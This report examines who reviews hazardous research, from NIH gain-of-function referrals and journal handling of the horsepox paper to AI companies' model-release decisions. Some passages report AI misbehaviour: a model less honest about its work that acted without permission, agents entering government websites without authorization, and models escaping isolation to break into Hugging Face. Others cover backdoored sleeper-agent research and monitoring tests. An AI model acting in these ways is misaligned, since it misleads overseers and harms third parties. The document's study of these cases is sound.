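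NIH's four referrals for department-level review can't fairly be compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects that NIH officials said they supported each year between December 2017 and June 2024 on agents covered by the dual-use policies. Those policies covered work on 15 listed agents, but a project reached department-level review only if it was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whether or not the pathogen was on the list. Much research on anthrax or botulinum toxin would never qualify, since neither spreads from person to person in the way that flu does. A fair comparison would require the number of proposals that came close enough to the definition to deserve a serious look, which nobody has published.

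The low number could plausibly reflect good filtering. A committee at the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research checks proposals before any referral. When it decides that one needs department-level review, the applicants can accept that, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Many scientists would presumably drop one experiment rather than wait for another committee. Their projects would not count as referrals, even though the system had worked. Other agencies avoided the problem by not funding such research. For example, the HHS office that pays for the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats told GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research.

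The definition is one reason to think officials missed some projects. Whether a project qualified depended on predictions about how far a virus would spread and how many people it would kill. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that officials would identify such proposals consistently, and HHS had not acted on that recommendation either by December 2025. If officials were applying different standards, some projects that deserved a referral probably did not get one.

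In mid-2016, before the 2017 rules and during the funding pause, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, based on government emails the group obtained, reports that members privately discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it proceed without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, and a decision can look careless in emails without being wrong. Still, the account describes a weakness of any referral system, because the people who decide whether to send a case upwards can end the review by deciding not to.

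The outcomes of the four cases also hint that the threshold was set too high rather than too low, though four cases are too few to prove this. Every project that reached the department was either changed or left without funding. If reviewers find something to improve in every project they see, they would probably have improved some projects just below the threshold too.

The pauses in 2025 are a reason not to simply lower the threshold. After the executive order, NIH paused 40 projects, ten times as many as it had referred since 2018. About half involved tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually regard as a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Other paused projects did not use a pathogen directly. They studied antibodies against deadly viruses, according to 虎嗅网. Some of the 40 may deserve closer review, but because such projects dominate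 the list, NIH seems to have applied a very broad definition in a hurry, and the higher number of pauses is not evidence of better judgement.

The old system probably missed some cases, because it depended on inconsistent definitions and on people who had reasons not to refer them. The figure of four is weak evidence of this, and no public evidence shows how many cases the system missed or how dangerous they would have been.

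HHS reports to the White House on the dual-use projects it finds, their risks and the measures taken to reduce them, but it does not publish that information. Publishing it would have made it easier to tell what reviewers have stopped. FDA officials told GAO they don't release such figures because nobody requires them to. Officials at the CDC and one other HHS agency said they would support publishing totals, including how many proposals the government turned down because of risk. GAO recommended publication, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

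Even with more openness, the benefits would be difficult to weigh. GAO interviewed eight experts on biosafety, biosecurity and biomedicine. Seven said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One said laboratories had used it to test quickly whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Another said it had no practical benefit, because companies develop medicines against threats that appear in nature. If the ITPRB draws its members from the same community, they will have the same disagreement.

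### A board with the power to refuse

Some members of Congress want a body that can do more than advise. The *Risky Research Review Act*, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in an earlier Congress, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Bills that followed in both chambers in March 2025 would have an independent board review proposals for high-risk research, and federal agencies could fund only those it approved.

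The proposed board would also have more control over which research it reviews. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists many kinds of research, including work that helps a pathogen evade human immunity, and lets the board add any other category of life-sciences research by majority vote. The ITPRB can write its own criteria for judging proposals, but it can't change the definitions that determine which proposals it sees. The White House sets those definitions and has to review the policy at least every four years. The proposed board could respond faster to hazards that nobody has thought to list, which may include some of the most serious ones. But it could also keep expanding its scope, since a majority vote would be enough to bring a whole field under its control.

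A law would be harder to undo than a policy, because Congress would have to pass another law to repeal it. The White House replaced the 2024 rules before universities had much experience of them, and a future president could abolish the ITPRB just as easily. Stability matters for a review board because its members learn from earlier cases and applicants need to know what they can propose.

Giving the board a binding vote would directly address the conflict of interest that Ehrlich saw in NSABB, because an agency that has already decided a project is worth funding could ignore advice it dislikes. But it would also strengthen reviewers' fear of blame, which leads them to refuse too much. A duty to explain refusals and a way for applicants to appeal would therefore be more necessary for this board than for an advisory one.

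Neither body could stop research that uses no federal money. Under the 2026 policy, universities that take federal life-sciences funds must also report potentially dangerous work funded by others, but a company with no federal grants does not have to report anything. The White House acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop such work everywhere, and an interagency group is to explore the options. The board proposed in the Risky Research Review Act would control federal funding, so it could not stop most research done without federal money.

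### Who reviews the paper?

Funding reviewers can reject an experiment, make it safer or attach conditions to the grant. Any of these steps may prevent a dangerous paper from being written, but none is a decision about publication. The policy does not forbid purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

The conditions are the closest the system comes to controlling what scientists publish. A risk mitigation plan can limit how the team shares information and require it to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript. The plan becomes part of the grant's terms, so a team that ignores it risks its funding. The policy also directs universities to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of research, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a particular paper would do so. An agency could write a condition requiring the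 IRE to read every manuscript from a risky project, but nothing requires the agency to do this.

The authors usually decide whether to publish. If a journal asks them to flag dangerous research in their cover letter, they must describe the precautions they took, any conditions their funder placed on information, and whether an IRE reviewed the work. A journal that doesn't ask may never learn that a national board had concerns about the experiment. The ITPRB has no role at this stage, even though its members may be the only people outside the laboratory who have studied the risks in detail.

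This matters most when an experiment produces the result the rules are meant to prevent. If the virologist's bird flu virus did become easier to spread among mammals, the work would have to stop within the day, and several officials would hear about it. By then the team would already know how the change had happened, and the policy gives no procedure for deciding what to do with that knowledge.

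## Do journals, preprint servers and conferences catch hazardous work?

When a team decides to publish a dangerous result, a journal editor is often the last person who can stop it. The 2026 US policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review, so how they handle such papers depends mostly on publishers' own rules.

Those rules go back to 2003, when 32 journal editors urged their colleagues to set up ways of reviewing papers for security risks. They advised that papers should contain enough detail for other scientists to verify the results, but that editors should remove information that would endanger the public, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. The two aims conflict whenever the dangerous part of a paper is its method. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out very similar principles, and adds that editors should consider changing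 or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefit to society.

### From submission to decision

Journals differ on who should spot hazardous work. NSABB (2010) found that *Nature* left this to its editors, while *Science* required authors and peer reviewers to alert the editors to dual-use material. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, combines several methods. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of listed pathogens, and how staff go through a set of questions about it. ASM's review forms have also had a box that referees can tick to alert the editor, according to the magazine *Science Editor*. The editor-in-chief reads any flagged paper and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

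Using several methods makes sense because each misses different things. Authors know their work best but want it published. Referees know the science but may never have thought about misuse, and a keyword search finds only the hazards that someone thought to list.

Springer's policy lets an editor take expert advice, order a separate peer review of the dual-use risk, and decline a paper whose risks outweigh its benefits. The publisher may also correct, retract or remove an article after publication, though this doesn't affect copies already downloaded. But *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reported in 2018 that editors had almost always published worrying papers on dangerous pathogens in full. They usually asked the authors for more detail about safety precautions and often ran an editorial alongside stressing the work's scientific value.

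### How often do journals refuse a paper?

Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that there were only two known refusals to publish in more than a decade, both because editors and authors could not agree about removing sensitive information. One paper described how smallpox virus could escape diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. The other modelled anthrax attacks. Gordon and colleagues report that, by 2023, the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. The two accounts may conflict, because Harris's source for the refusals is an article about review at those same journals.

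Neither count shows how many papers the editors looked at, but figures from PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, give a rough idea. In Tingey and Yousif's *“Do-it-yourself” Smallpox study renews debate on ethical concerns in scientific research*, a spokesperson said that PLOS published about 30,000 articles a year and rejected half of what it received. Its dual-use committee met about a dozen times a year, once for each case, so it saw roughly one submission in 5,000.

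Harris thinks refusals are rare because seriously risky manuscripts are rare. Editors may also fail to recognize them, or be reluctant to act, since many see restrictions as an attack on sharing results. Older surveys suggest few editors were prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-sciences journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

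A 2011 survey of 127 editors, which Harris cites, had similar results. Only 11 said their journal had a written policy, and nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts.

More recently, Hurst and Bobier found relevant policies at roughly half of the top life-sciences journals they examined. Leading journals are probably more likely than others to have a policy, so the apparent large improvement may partly reflect the choice of journals. Having a policy also doesn't show how well a journal applies it.

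Publishers may have better figures that they have not released. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) found that organizations with established practices for managing biological risks rarely document them formally and are reluctant to share them publicly. The researchers began with 380 organizations, found some evidence of such practices at 52, and completed nine case studies.

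A journal's refusal may achieve little if the next journal's editors don't know about it. In 2010, NSABB found no journal with a policy for manuscripts that raised dual-use concerns but failed on scientific merit. Researchers could submit such a manuscript elsewhere. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the most lenient journal decides for all of them. Editors could warn one another, but they would have to relax the confidentiality that authors expect.

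### PLOS ONE and the horsepox paper

David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had built a horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA by the summer of 2016. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the horsepox work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. US rules on dual-use research did not cover the work.

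A couple of journals turned the paper down, and at least one mentioned biosecurity, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). *PLOS ONE* sent it to the dual-use committee PLOS had created after the H5N1 dispute. About seven members discussed it by email for a couple of weeks. They consulted no outside security experts because they thought they had enough expertise themselves. They unanimously supported publication, and the paper appeared in January 2018.

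In a statement, PLOS said the committee had found that the study used methods scientists had already applied to other viruses, such as polio and flu, and did not provide new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". The committee also judged that the possible benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks.

Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, disputed both parts of this in *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (Pandora Report, 2018). The horsepox genome is more than 15 times as long as flu's, and the horsepox paper explained how the team had overcome the difficulties this caused. The methods would also work for smallpox, as Evans had told the WHO. As for the benefits, the United States already stockpiled a vaccine without the heart problems that the new one was meant to avoid,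 and had no interest in developing another.

Grant McFadden, who chaired the committee, told NPR that professionals in synthetic biology would consider the technical advance fairly minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, disagreed and said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that their work is dual-use research of concern, but argue that talented scientists can extract the knowledge from earlier papers, and that the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. But skilled scientists who have never worked with pox viruses might have the training and facilities and lack the insider knowledge, so a detailed paper would help them most.

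The case for the benefits had a weakness that the committee may not have known about. The paper described the only known natural specimen of horsepox as "unavailable for investigation". NPR found that the CDC had a sample, and that Evans had asked about it in 2014 but never completed a request. Evans told NPR that old restrictions on the sample might have stopped Tonix from selling a vaccine based on it, which is a commercial reason for building the virus. The head of Tonix said he would not have wanted to build it if he had known about the sample. A call to the CDC could have revealed this before publication. Inglesby (2018) complains in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that nobody published the committee's deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it checked.

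The committee was not very independent of the author either. McFadden had published papers with Evans, and both had served on the WHO's smallpox research committee. McFadden explained that pretty much everyone who studies pox viruses knows everyone else. That is a good reason to bring in people from outside the field. Another member, Ron Atlas, had helped present the editors' joint statement in 2003. Atlas saw the letters opposing publication only a few days before the paper came out, and doubted that they would have changed the verdict.

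David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thought it reasonable to ask the journal to hold back some details while people discussed the risks. Evans had already told a WHO meeting in November 2016 that the synthesis had worked, so redaction could not have hidden that it was possible. It could still have protected the method, and Inglesby points out that the researchers did not need to publish the method to study the virus as a vaccine. PLOS's statement does not mention this option. A delay would have done little harm, since any vaccine was years away. But the company said a patent application would have made the work public anyway, and the journal had no control over that.

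Noyce and Evans report that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request, and that the agencies' comments guided the final version. The committee may have been right that refusing to publish would achieve little, but it relied on specialists in the same small field to judge a security risk, and published too little of its reasoning for anyone to check. Inglesby wanted a national advisory board to help editors with such decisions, but thought that oversight should mainly happen before an experiment begins, because authors need only one willing journal to publish their work.

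### Preprints

Authors can also avoid journal review by posting a *preprint*, a version of a paper put online before peer review. bioRxiv, a large biology server, does screen submissions. It and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, decline papers that might jeopardize public health measures under a "do no harm" policy, according to *The Story behind the Science*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they refused all papers that predicted treatments purely by computer. Those refusals show that a server can act firmly, but the concern then was flawed research, and finding papers that are correct and dangerous takes different expertise.

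Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much dual-use material reaches bioRxiv. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents and related terms, and found 2,361 matches. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, such as whether the work might change which hosts a pathogen infects. The model scored each preprint three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. Of these, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern. If the remaining 1,361 matches were flagged at the same rate, the total flagged would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints searched.

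The 550 flagged bioRxiv preprints may not all be dangerous. Human experts did not check the results on a large scale, and abstracts leave out most of the technical detail that would make a paper hazardous. The scores also depended heavily on the model. A second model gave the screened preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so it would presumably have flagged far fewer.

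The method looks more useful as a first filter. At that rate, bioRxiv would have had to examine about five flagged papers a week. A few specialists could read that many in full and ask the authors questions before the papers went online.

Sharma and colleagues released their study as a preprint, linked to their code, and named one of the flagged papers as an example. This makes their work easier to check, but a tool for finding worrying papers is also useful to someone who wants to misuse them, so releasing it may create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

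Once a preprint is public, a journal can refuse to endorse the paper but can't keep its contents from readers. Publishers and editors who met at the WHO in September 2025 discussed the weaknesses created by alternative routes to publication such as this, and called for better management of sensitive data and code, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

### AI conferences and code-sharing sites

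AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, began to require authors to describe the broader impact of their research, and another, ICLR, introduced a code of ethics for 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) welcomed these steps, but warned that impact statements would be counterproductive if authors wrote them after finishing the research, merely to avoid rejection.

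Under NeurIPS's 2021 ethics guidelines, ethics reviewers comment on papers that technical reviewers flag. The authors can reply, and the people deciding on the paper take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves, but in extreme cases the conference's programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is. Reviewers may flag papers over privacy, consent or discrimination as well as misuse, so the number of flagged papers is a poor measure of how many contain information hazards. A record of the papers refused because of their risks would be more informative. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended keeping one that includes each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions.

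By 2024, the NeurIPS checklist also had authors state whether their paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. This question is useful because it covers the data or model as well as the paper. Authors might describe controlled access, or a decision to release scores and withhold dangerous text, as *The Entanglement Wall* did. But they may answer "no" if they justify it, and reviewers can't tell from a description of a safeguard whether it works. AI journals seem to ask less often, since Hurst and Bobier found dual-use policies at only 22% of those they examined.

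The bigger problem is that review can come too late. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before its reviewers have finished, and authors can upload code and trained models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face without a conference's approval. If an ethics reviewer objects months later, the conference can reject the paper and the site can take down the files, but neither can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Late review is even less useful for AI models than for biology papers, because someone who reads the horsepox paper still needs a laboratory and considerable skill to use it, while someone who downloads a model may need only a suitable computer.

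Public pressure has sometimes persuaded a publisher to act. In 2020, researchers pressed Springer to withdraw a paper that claimed to predict criminality from people's faces. Withdrawal made sense because much of the likely harm came from the credibility a respected publisher would give the claim. It would do less to limit the harm from a model that helps people break into computers, because the model works without a publisher's endorsement.

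## Who decides today whether a dangerous AI model or dataset is released?

Companies usually release powerful AI models without seeking approval from a journal or conference. Their own staff decide what to release, largely under rules the companies wrote. The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

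OpenAI chose which versions of the model to release and when. It first published one with 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, outside research groups studied the model's risks, such as how convincing people found its text.

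But other people could also decide whether to release such a model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would publish it. He decided against it after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their reproduction, arguing that anyone with about $50,000 worth of computing could do the same. This was a small-scale case of the unilateralist's curse, since two of the three parties able to release such a model were holding back when the third published, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model.

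Few teams could reproduce today's strongest models, so a developer that withholds one can expect the effect to last longer than it did in 2019.

### The committee inside the company

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards for a new model. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the top level, "Critical", must also have safeguards during development.

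OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, explains its tests. Staff look for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, staff sort models into three tiers of capability. In biology, a second-tier model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a third-tier model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one.

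OpenAI's staff first run a large set of evaluations, having decided in advance which scores would be worrying. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. Staff therefore also consider evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and what might make them no longer hold.

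OpenAI's framework doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Two careful committees could disagree about the same results, much as NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper, but at OpenAI everyone with a formal say works for the company or sits on one of its boards. OpenAI may ask outside experts to test a model or advise the Safety Advisory Group, but it doesn't have to. It publishes its test results in a *system card*, a long report that accompanies a model's launch, and it must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days.

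Anthropic has a comparable document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, specialists write up what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and colleagues comment. A Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's published risk assessment. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic decided whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level". The version adopted in February 2026 keeps the capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgement.

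### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Employees got an early version on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, solely for cyber defence.

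The Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Under that policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted the model because of a separate judgement about hacking. This showed caution, but it also means that Anthropic did not decide the most important release question it had faced by its written rules. The company could have sold the model to the public without breaking those rules, and it might have done so under different managers or more commercial pressure. The system card uses "we" throughout its account of the decision and does not identify the person or committee that made it.

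The evidence behind such judgements is also becoming less objective. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. The company fell back on trends in performance, which it called noisy, and on employees' impressions, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. It also said it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. The interests of the people assessing a model matter more when the assessment depends on their impressions than when a clear test result settles the question.

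Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model before its release, and Anthropic included their findings in its risk assessment. These testers could have changed the outcome by finding something alarming, but none could forbid or require a release. Anthropic also chose the partners, who got a head start over all other defenders.

The company wrote that it restricted the model because the skills that make it useful to defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. This reason supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. Defenders who get the model first have time to make repairs, but the restriction cannot stop the capability from spreading once other developers catch up.

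Anthropic treated the restriction as temporary. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two further models that the company released in June. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. The public could pay to use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards that Anthropic admitted were imperfect. According to Anthropic's announcement, these safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Because customers reach both models through Anthropic's computers, the company can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw a model.

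### A cancelled launch and new gates at OpenAI

OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. US senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to reconsider, and was still waiting for answers to his questions at the end of the month. In a statement quoted in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026) on the Drudge Retort, he complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing."

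He made this complaint in response to a decision he welcomed. On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

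Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, while Zeff and IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported a cancellation. Either way, the decision is the best public evidence that a developer's internal review can stop a valuable product a few weeks before launch.

This case is weaker evidence about what happens when a company is under less scrutiny. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company in that position has its own reasons to be careful, and outsiders can't tell how it would have treated the same test results a year earlier.

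In November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages with a safety review before each move to the next. Reviewers must assess both the model and the safeguards around it. The stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them, are:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
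| Research | Staff train and test it in an isolated system without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers use it for whatever they like | The model's own good behaviour, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

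Before OpenAI employees can use a model for real work, staff test whether it gets around safety restrictions and whether monitoring could detect misbehaviour. They also replay records of past coding sessions to see how the model would have acted. Before public release, they run more tests, publish a system card and re-examine any alarms the model set off during staff use. For the most capable models, OpenAI also brings in third-party testers before public release.

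The earlier of the two reviews covers the risk that a model causes harm without being released, which a release decision can't address. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a committee that looked only at planned releases would never have considered it. A flu laboratory has a similar problem, since a virus can escape whether or not anyone publishes a paper about it.

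Even so, the same people are still in charge of the reviews. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about disclosure. The group therefore influences both the decision to release a model and what the public later learns about how that decision turned out.

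OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, full arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that standard "aspirational" for now. A written argument would at least give outside readers specific claims to criticize.

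### Moonshot's open models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its main models, so each release is final. It made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

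Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. But in one of ten attempts it finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it network access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

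A cautious reviewer might still have approved the release. Stronger models were already on sale, and the simulated network had nobody defending it. The weak safeguards also matter less than they seem to, because anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away. For an open-weight release, the model's abilities without safeguards matter more. But the American models that beat Kimi K3 run on their makers' computers behind active filters, so comparing it with them understates what a criminal would gain from a model that nobody monitors.

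Moonshot handled its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, differently. It announced the model in October, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot released the new model with about five-sixths of the improvement intact.

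The reduction may not last either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Leaving material out of the later training presumably doesn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to teach the model the missing material. Still, the removal probably deters people who want a tool that works immediately, and Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a worse score on a test many customers would have liked it to win.

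Moonshot made this decision itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights appeared. That is slightly too strong, because the two government institutes had tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and could have done the same again in the 12 days between the announcement and the 4 November deadline. But nobody outside the company can check the 90.5% without the untrimmed version. Once the weights are public, a test that finds the model more dangerous than Moonshot thought can only serve as a warning.

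### What outside evaluators can change

The government institutes examine models and report their findings. Their report on Kimi K3 contains measurements but no recommendation about release. It may have influenced Moonshot's decision to trim the next model three months later, but the only evidence is the timing. Publishing such a report gives software makers a few days' warning and makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance. It doesn't give anyone the power to stop the release, which would require the kind of law that a later section discusses.

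Private evaluators depend more on the developer, which grants them access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which are among the things NSABB's critics had found lacking. It is a pilot, and OpenAI asked the four groups to evaluate its work, not to approve its models.

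Outside advice changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Because anyone would be able to retrain the models, the company first trained its own versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and measured how dangerous they were. Outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, then reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's model card, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a new biology test and replaced an outdated one. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained models fell short of the "High" level, and OpenAI published the weights.

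The reviewers changed the evidence but, as far as anyone can tell, not the decision. Their work was still useful, because if the better tests had produced a worse result, OpenAI would have had to hold the models back or explain why it was ignoring its own framework. But the company chose which half of the recommendations to follow, and it left out three that the experts considered urgent.

Leahy's 2019 case may still be the clearest example of outsiders changing an AI release decision. The outsiders had no authority over him, and he had no shareholders, customers or launch date. Persuading a company is harder, because the person they convince may not be the one who decides.

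### Deliberately flawed models, test questions and biological AI

Committees seldom review smaller research artifacts. The authors decide whether to release them, and often explain why in a sentence or two near the end of the paper. Without needing outside approval, Wang and colleagues released their medically biased models in full, and *The Entanglement Wall* withheld its most dangerous text.

Jan Betley and colleagues faced a harder choice in 2025. They trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that some of the models also gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations, such as that AI should enslave humans. They published the training data, which let other researchers confirm the result and look for its cause, as several teams soon did. The data are also of little use to criminals, who can easily find insecure code elsewhere.

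Anthropic was more guarded with its 2024 "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survived safety training. It published a detailed paper but not the trained models. Such redaction protects less than it does in biology, because a competent team can use the paper to plant a similar backdoor in an open-weight model within days. The danger of the resulting model depends on the one the team started with. A deceptive version of a weak model is mainly useful for research, but releasing a deceptive version of the strongest model would also give people access to its other abilities. It would therefore make sense to review the release of such a model organism at least as strictly as the release of the model it was built from.

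Harmful training sets also carry a risk that has no close parallel in biology. Developers collect text from the internet to train their next models, so examples of an AI deceiving its users may teach a later AI to do the same. Authors can easily reduce this risk by putting the data in a password-protected file and posting the password beside it, which keeps out automated collectors and hardly inconveniences researchers.

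Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge can also be dangerous to release, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself contain useful hints. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material without including it, and the researchers filtered out sensitive information before release. Because the test is indirect, a model might do well on it and still be no help with a weapon, so developers who rely on such a test can overestimate the danger. Developers who want a more direct test have to keep its questions private, which prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

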